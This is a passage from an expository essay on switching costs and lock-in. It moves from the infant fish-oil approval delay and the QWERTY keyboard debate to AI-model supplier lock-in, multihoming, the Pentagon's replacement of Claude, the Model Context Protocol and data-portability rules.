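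Scott Alexander (2021), in *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, reconstructed the delay from a speech by Kathleen Gura, the Boston pharmacist who did most to get Omegaven approved. Gura's team wrote almost 20 grant proposals and kept hearing that "everyone knows it's not the lipids". Fresenius had a cheap product for a rare disease and did not want to pay for US approval. It applied only in 2012, after Gura's team campaigned in the media. The FDA had allowed the first emergency import within 48 hours and later helped pay for a small study. Alexander calls that study randomised, which does not match the design in the 2009 paper. Boston's doctors then refused to run a larger trial because they thought it wrong to give some babies soybean oil.

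Coordination explains little of this directly. If every US hospital had agreed to switch at the same time, each would still have needed the FDA's permission, and general approval would still have required an application from Fresenius. Fresenius would have paid for the application while the babies received most of the benefit, so this was a case where the decision-maker was not the main beneficiary. The funders' disbelief was an information problem. The approval rules made both problems worse, because nobody could use the product routinely until somebody had paid for the application.

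Yudkowsky does give coordination an indirect role. He argues that researchers get little credit for repeating other people's studies, so nobody runs the large trial that would settle the matter, and that voters trapped by their electoral system cannot change the law. Alexander attributes the missing trial first to a lack of money and then to the ethical objection. The argument about voters is harder to test. Simplicio objects that European countries with other voting systems also have many foolish rules, and Cecie concedes that those systems have different flaws.

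The blogger Kevin Drum thought Gura's story showed that the FDA was not at fault. Alexander replied in *Contra Drum On The Fish Oil Story* that the agency's staff had behaved well, but within a system that made approval far too slow and expensive. He also reduced his estimate of the delay from twenty years to between five and ten. Alexander's complaint is reasonable, but a cheaper approval process would have helped without any agreement among doctors.

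### Is the alternative really better?

Yudkowsky's three causes are broad enough to cover almost any failure. He classes cognitive bias under poor information by what he calls a "sleight-of-hand". If an observer can see that an official is biased but cannot convince the official, the observer has information the official lacks. He admits this is a bit silly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised the book's account of how bureaucracies fail. Alexander's 2017 review gave more attention to how readers could tell a real failure from their own overconfidence. Yudkowsky's answer is to work through the incentives in each case and to test one's judgement with bets and predictions.

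Economists had already debated a similar question about QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout, which Varian used in his slides as the example of a collective switching cost. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout had survived by historical accident. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. August Dvorak's later layout never caught on, although its supporters said it was much faster.

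Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. They criticised the controls in a 1944 US Navy test and suspected that Dvorak had been involved in it. In a 1956 government test, typists who retrained on his layout did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra practice. David later answered that early accidents can determine which standard wins, whether or not the result is inefficient.

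Whether a group chose badly at the start and whether it should move now are separate questions. Suppose each other person on the new site in the 100-user example is worth 1.2 instead of 1.5. People choosing for the first time should all pick the new site. But people already on the old one would each gain 19.8 by moving together and lose 20 in switching, so they should stay, at least until enough newcomers are expected. The case for changing keyboards now depends even less on coordination, because a typist can select Dvorak's layout in a computer's settings without waiting for anyone else. The main remaining obstacle is learning to type again.

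## Lock-in to AI platforms and standards (2023 to 2026)

Many companies use an AI model through an API, an interface that takes a request from their software and returns the model's answer. Switching to a rival's model may only require editing a few lines of code, but the files, habits and contracts that build up around a model are harder to move.

### How interchangeable are the models?

In May 2023 a Google engineer's memo leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". "Moat" is business slang for anything that stops rivals from taking a firm's customers. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked two months earlier, and volunteers were already adapting it. The engineer complained that these volunteers were doing things with $100 and a small model that Google struggled to do with $10 million and a model about forty times the size. The engineer expected that customers would not pay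 for a restricted model once free ones were about as good.

Routing services have since made switching easier. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading one, OpenRouter, which accepts requests in a single format and passes them to any of hundreds of models. It can choose a supplier by price or speed, and customers can name a second model in case the first fails. OpenRouter adds a 5.5% fee when customers buy credits, or $550 on $10,000 of use. During 2025 Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the service at some point. None of the ten most used models in December had been released by February.

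Customers don't simply choose the cheapest model, though, as they would if the models were interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic by December 2025. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's data, found almost no relation between a model's price and its use. Switching costs are a poor explanation, because OpenRouter nearly removes them. More likely, the tests miss differences that customers care about. The legal software company Harvey, which had built its product entirely on OpenAI's models, tested others on legal work and found that Google's Gemini was best at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis. It now uses models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

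Using several competing suppliers at once, as Harvey does, is called multihoming. Ramp, which handles company cards and bills, can measure it from payments. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Ramp economist Kharazian reported that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier. Among Ramp customers that used at least one of the two, 52% used both by May 2026, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). The 52% figure is much higher partly because it leaves out businesses that use neither. Ramp also reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier.

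Among very large companies, multihoming is the norm. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 of them for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) reports that 81% of those surveyed were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% in mid-2025. In a survey by Menlo Ventures, only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Costa warns that Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and Menlo in Anthropic. Still, the two surveys together suggest that companies add suppliers much more often than they drop them.

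Varian advised that a second supplier gives a buyer bargaining power, but it does so only if the buyer can move work to it. Demirer and colleagues doubt that most buyers can do this, or at least that most do. In data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms sent over 90% of their use to a single model. Azure offered mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so firms that used several models often got them from one supplier. Kharazian is unsure whether businesses that pay two suppliers will keep doing so or are testing the second before choosing one.

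### Building switching costs above the model

In *Up the Stack*, an essay from mid-2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the writer Akash Kapur accept much of the leaked memo's argument but expect lock-in anyway. They describe selling a model's output as a commodity business. At least three companies make models of similar quality at similar cost, and customers can compare them on hundreds of public tests. Competition should therefore push the price down to about the cost of serving each request, as it would in Shapiro and Varian's model if switching were free.

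That would leave very little to pay for the data centres. Narayanan and Kapur use an estimate that the industry will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. At a net profit margin of 5%, recovering that investment over five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output. They therefore expect AI companies to earn their profits from products built on the models, where the companies can create switching costs. Enterprise software firms have used switching costs to keep gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

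Some of these costs come from embedding AI in a customer's work. An assistant accumulates a memory of past conversations, indexed documents, custom instructions and automated procedures, and a rival's assistant starts with none of them. This is Shapiro and Varian's lock-in through data, which grows with use. Narayanan and Kapur think it could be strongest with AI agents sold as "digital workers", such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026. An agent that works with every team may accumulate knowledge that nobody wrote down, and the company may then be unable to replace it. But they are unsure how long this lock-in would last. Much of the valuable data sits in older systems run by firms such as Salesforce and SAP, and AI companies cannot easily reach it. Open standards may also make it easy to replace the software that coordinates the agents.

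An ecosystem of companies making complementary products would be another barrier, but Narayanan and Kapur see little sign of one. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT never became popular, and the plugins for Anthropic's Claude are too few or too slight to stop customers from leaving. AI companies might also improve their models by training on customers' data, which would attract more customers and more data. Most businesses have so far refused to allow this, although one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start the cycle.

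AI companies have also given complementors reason to be wary. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding product built on Claude, when OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic was then building up its own coding product, Claude Code. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product. Unlike Anderson's platforms, which courted developers until they had won the market, Anthropic began restricting some developers before any company had won. Developers who lose access can currently switch to another company's model, or to a cheap open one from China. This limits the damage and gives them a strong reason to keep their products portable.

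Commercial barriers are more familiar and include multi-year contracts, prepaid credits and discounts for committed spending. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that these will hold large customers for long, because experienced buyers will insist on a way out before signing and competition authorities can easily examine a contract. Bundling may last longer. When Microsoft includes its Copilot assistant in office software that a company already pays for, a separate assistant looks expensive at any price. OpenAI and Anthropic have no office suite to bundle with, so this barrier mostly works against them.

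People also get used to a particular product's quirks, and may lose the ability to do the work unaided. Some become attached to a model's manner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the slogan #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and this time protests did not bring it back. These users were attached to one model rather than to OpenAI, so OpenAI removed a source of lock-in when it withdrew the model.

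Narayanan and Kapur add that buyers may struggle to judge how much AI contributed to writing or advice, even after receiving it. So they may stay with a brand they trust even though their switching costs are almost zero. Strictly speaking, this is the problem of unobservable quality that Anderson described in software security, and easier switching would do little to solve it.

### The Pentagon removes Claude

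In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to replace an AI supplier on political orders. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In late February President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

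Claude was hard to replace at the time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said the department had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). xAI did not become the second company approved for classified use, after Anthropic, until the week of the ban (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting (Scientific American, *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

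Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, contained many prompts and procedures that its developers had built with Claude, two people familiar with it told Reuters (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so replacing Claude requires testing each prompt again as well as finding another model.

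The Pentagon planned to finish moving off Anthropic's products by the end of August. On 10 September Michael said that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The process took a little over seven months.

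Accounts differ on how smoothly the change went. Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". According to 정, the BBC attributed the missed deadline to Claude's presence in several systems and named Maven as one that had used it. 정 also relays the BBC's estimate of a delay of about two months, though early October is only just over one month past the deadline. Both accounts could be true if Maven moved early and other systems caused the delay. But Michael had good reason to make the change sound easy, and "months ago" doesn't specify when the work moved.

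Michael also said that Maven's users much preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on those systems, such as the lack of API access, so the remark is weak evidence about which model is better.

The Pentagon case shows that even a deeply embedded model can be replaced in months, at least when rivals are eager for the work. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary customers, who can choose whether to leave. The Pentagon had to switch whatever the cost, which these accounts do not report, and it may have tolerated disruption that a business would have refused. The case also does not show how much more expensive or how much worse Claude would have had to become before the Pentagon left by choice.

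### The Model Context Protocol

One switching cost for AI models is the work of reconnecting a new model to outside tools. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free standard for connecting models to tools such as calendars, databases and code stores. The owner of a tool writes a small program, called a server, that lists what the tool can do and what information each action needs. The application running the model reads the list, the model chooses an action, and the application sends the request to the server.

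Connecting 5 models to 40 tools takes 200 separate connections without a common standard, but only 45 implementations with one, because each model and each tool needs to support the standard only once. A customer who changes models can also keep the same tool servers. OpenAI adopted one such standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in March 2025, and Google said soon afterwards that it would support it too. Customers still have to check that the new model chooses the right tools and uses them correctly, which may take longer than connecting them.

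MCP itself then becomes harder to replace. A better protocol would begin with no tools, and developers would have little reason to support it while every application used MCP. This is a collective switching cost, like the one that kept Yudkowsky's buyers and sellers on Craigslist. In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, with OpenAI among the co-founders. One company can now less easily exploit the standard, but leaving it is still as hard as before. A translator between MCP and a newer protocol would make switching easier, and should be fairly simple to write because the messages are simple. This lock-in is therefore probably weaker than that of an operating system.

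Companies can also become locked in through proprietary extras added to an open standard. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, gives the example of Oracle's databases. They used SQL, which other databases also understood, but Oracle added its own extension, PL/SQL, for writing procedures inside the database. Customers who had used PL/SQL for decades had to rewrite those procedures before they could leave. Messer sells AI products and so has an interest in giving this warning, but the mechanism is sound. A company could connect all its tools through MCP and still depend on one supplier's memory or agent software.

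MCP is also a test of Anderson's claim that platforms add security late. The first version had no standard way for a server to check what a user had permitted an application to do (authorisation), so developers who needed one had to arrange their own. The March 2025 revision added an optional method based on OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. A June revision required applications to state which server a permission was for, which makes it harder for a malicious server to reuse the permission elsewhere.

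The order fits Anderson's account, since the first version was easier for developers to support without these checks. The timing fits less well, because authorisation arrived after four months, just as OpenAI was adopting the standard and well before MCP was entrenched. A more innocent explanation is that early servers mostly ran on the user's own computer, where authorisation was less necessary, and it became pressing once servers moved onto the internet. MCP is therefore an example of shipping first and securing later, but it gives little support to the idea that security is added only after a platform has won.

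### Making it cheaper to leave

Suppliers that want new customers have reason to make joining easier. By 2026 Anthropic and Google both had tools for importing another assistant's memory. The user gives the old assistant a prepared request to list what it remembers, then copies the answer into the new one. This takes minutes and doesn't require the old supplier's help, but the list may be incomplete and contains much less than a full history of conversations. Switching is harder for businesses. If they have paid to adapt a closed model to their own work, the adapted model usually stays on the supplier's servers, and they can take only the examples they used to adapt it.

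The European Union's Data Act gives customers a legal right to switch cloud suppliers. Since 12 September 2025, suppliers have had to let a customer leave with no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the transfer within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. They may charge only what the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing for it. The rules cover software supplied over the internet as well as rented computers, so they probably apply to many AI services. Customers can take the data they put in and the results they got out, but they have no right to the supplier's trade secrets. A supplier may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

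In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the cloud market and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. It identified fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds as obstacles to switching. The inquiry recommended that the authority consider using its newer powers over dominant digital firms, which would let it impose specific rules on the two companies. Cloud lock-in matters for AI because many businesses buy models through their cloud supplier. For some time Azure sold OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's, while Amazon and Google sold Anthropic's, so changing models could mean opening an account with another cloud. Narayanan and Kapur think competition authorities have concentrated too much on this infrastructure and should also look at the products built on it. They want rules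 on portability before customers become locked in.

AI may reduce switching costs more quickly than either set of rules, because much of what makes switching hard is tedious work that AI can now do. In 2025 Airbnb's engineers described using language models to convert nearly 3,500 test files from one software framework to another in six weeks. They had expected the work to take a year and a half by hand.

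Suppose a rival would save a company $1,000 a month for 24 months. At an interest rate of 1% a month, those savings are worth

$1,000 × (1 − 1.01⁻²⁴)/0.01 ≈ $21,200

today. If migration costs $30,000, the company should refuse and stay with a supplier that charges it $1,000 a month too much. If AI does enough of the work to cut the cost to $15,000, the company should accept, and it comes out about $6,200 ahead.

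The company may not have to move, because the old supplier may cut its price instead. With a migration cost of $15,000, the old supplier can charge at most about $706 a month more than the rival before leaving becomes worthwhile, so it would have to cut its price by about $294 a month to keep the customer. Over two years, that cut is also worth about $6,200. But discounts at sign-up would shrink too, as in Shapiro and Varian's price model.

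The result depends heavily on how long the saving lasts. If a better or cheaper model will probably appear in six months, the saving is worth only about $5,800, and the company should not pay even $15,000. When the leading model changes every few months, customers may do better to spend the money on making their systems work with any model, to avoid paying for a full migration each time.

Some kinds of lock-in remain even when migration becomes cheaper. An AI agent can convert a company's files and rewrite its prompts, but the company must still check the results, and checking may cost a hospital or bank more than the conversion. The agent also cannot cancel a contract or persuade the company's customers and suppliers to move at the same time.
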